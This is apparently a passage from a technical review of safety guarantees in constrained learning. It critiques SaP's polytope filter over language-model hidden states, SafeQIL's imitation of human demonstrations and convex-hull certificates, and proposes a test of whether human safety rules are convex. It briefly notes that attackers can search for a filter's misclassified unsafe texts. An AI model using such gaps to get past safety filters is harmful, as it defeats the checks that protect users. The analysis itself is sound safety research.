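A certified hull contains only weighted averages of safe examples, whereas a fitted polytope contains everything its facets do not exclude. Training places those facets wherever they separate the labelled examples well. There may be a wide region without examples between the safe examples and a facet, and all of it counts as safe because nobody has labelled a counterexample there.

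The facets also misclassify some labelled examples. In the test with all 14 kinds of harm, the polytope accepted 5.2% of the unsafe texts, or about 760 of them. This may be a good result for a filter, but a proof of safety cannot allow any such errors. An attacker can also search for them, so the error rate on ordinary texts does not limit how often attacks succeed. Even a perfect polytope would not guarantee safe steering, because Chen and colleagues solve for the smallest change only approximately, in a few steps, and the altered state may still violate a facet.

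The safety theorem does not apply to these hidden states because it concerns the *expected* costs of a policy, whereas SaP classifies each text by a single hidden state. No theorem guarantees that the average of two safe hidden states is safe. The concept encoder also allows the safe set to be nonconvex in the original hidden states. For example, if the encoder turns a number $h$ into the features $\max(0,h)$ and $\max(0,-h)$, their sum is $|h|$. A single flat facet in these features can then require $|h| \ge 1$, which is the rule for keeping at least a metre away from a post.

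Chen and colleagues gave up the exact hull because Quickhull's running time grows as $N^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, and two of their models have hidden states with 4,096 dimensions. But the linear program with one weight per example can test whether a point is in the hull without computing facets. The bigger obstacle is that hardly any new text would pass this test, just as hardly any new ImageNet photographs did with 30 features. SaP accepts far more by using labelled unsafe examples, but it loses the guarantee. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory and leave formal guarantees to future work.

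### Learning from people without a certificate

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested their method, SafeQIL, on human demonstrations. They recorded 40 keyboard-controlled runs for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot problems. The robots had to reach goals, circle inside a boundary, press buttons or push an object. The simulator assigns a cost to unsafe events, but the learner cannot see this cost. The human demonstrators completed every task with a cost of zero.

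SafeQIL is given the task's reward and learns by trial and error in the simulator. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, the method adds a penalty and discourages estimates of expected reward that are higher than those for a similar demonstrated state. This is meant to guide the robot back to familiar situations without inferring the constraints.

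| Task | Human cost | SafeQIL cost | Cost of a learner that ignores safety | Human reward | SafeQIL reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals | 0 | 34.2 | 49.2 | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 0 | 29.3 | 392.2 | 24.3 | 27.1 |
| Press buttons | 0 | 70.1 | 299.3 | 14.1 | −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 | 57.2 | 245.4 | 7.5 | −0.6 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with a learner that ignored safety, but it was never as safe as the people it learned from. On two tasks it also earned a negative reward. The averages come from three random seeds, and some results vary widely. The cost on the button-pressing task, for example, has a standard deviation of 73.0. Removing the limit on expected reward in unfamiliar states lowered the average cost on the first task from 34.2 to 29.0 but made the results less consistent.

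Papadopoulos and Vouros prove that an action in an unfamiliar state never has a higher value than the demonstrated actions. The proof assumes that each state is classified as either safe or unsafe, and they note that the inequality can fail when the classification is a probability, as it is in SafeQIL. The inequality also concerns expected reward, so it would not bound the cost even if it held.

If the demonstrators' expected cost really was zero, every policy in a hull with a feature that counts unsafe events would also have zero expected cost. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe CoCoRL's guarantee but did not include CoCoRL in their comparison, so it is unknown how much reward such a hull would allow on these tasks. The hull might contain no useful policy apart from the demonstrated ones.

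### The premise that no experiment tested

The experiments agree with the proofs where the premises held by construction. In one-state problems, gridworlds and driving, Lindner and colleagues found that no policy inside the hull violated the constraints. But they had written the constraints to be linear, which guaranteed that the true safe set was convex. Rosolia and Borrelli's racetrack limits were convex because of the coordinates they chose. SaP fits a convex shape to people's judgements of harmful text, which do not come from a formula, without checking whether averages of safe examples are safe. SafeQIL's demonstrators were human, but the simulator defined the costs, and the method does not use convexity.

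So no experiment here has tested whether an unwritten rule that people follow is convex in the features an engineer has chosen. An engineer could test this by recording real drivers, building the hull, running new policies from inside it in a realistic simulator, and having experienced drivers judge the results without knowing which policies are new. If the recorded drivers were safe and the measurements accurate, a single clearly unsafe policy would show that the safe set is not convex or that the features omit something important. If 300 randomly chosen policies were all safe, the engineer could be 95% confident that at most 1% of policies chosen in the same way are unsafe. The sample should consist of policies that a planner produces for realistic tasks, not random averages.
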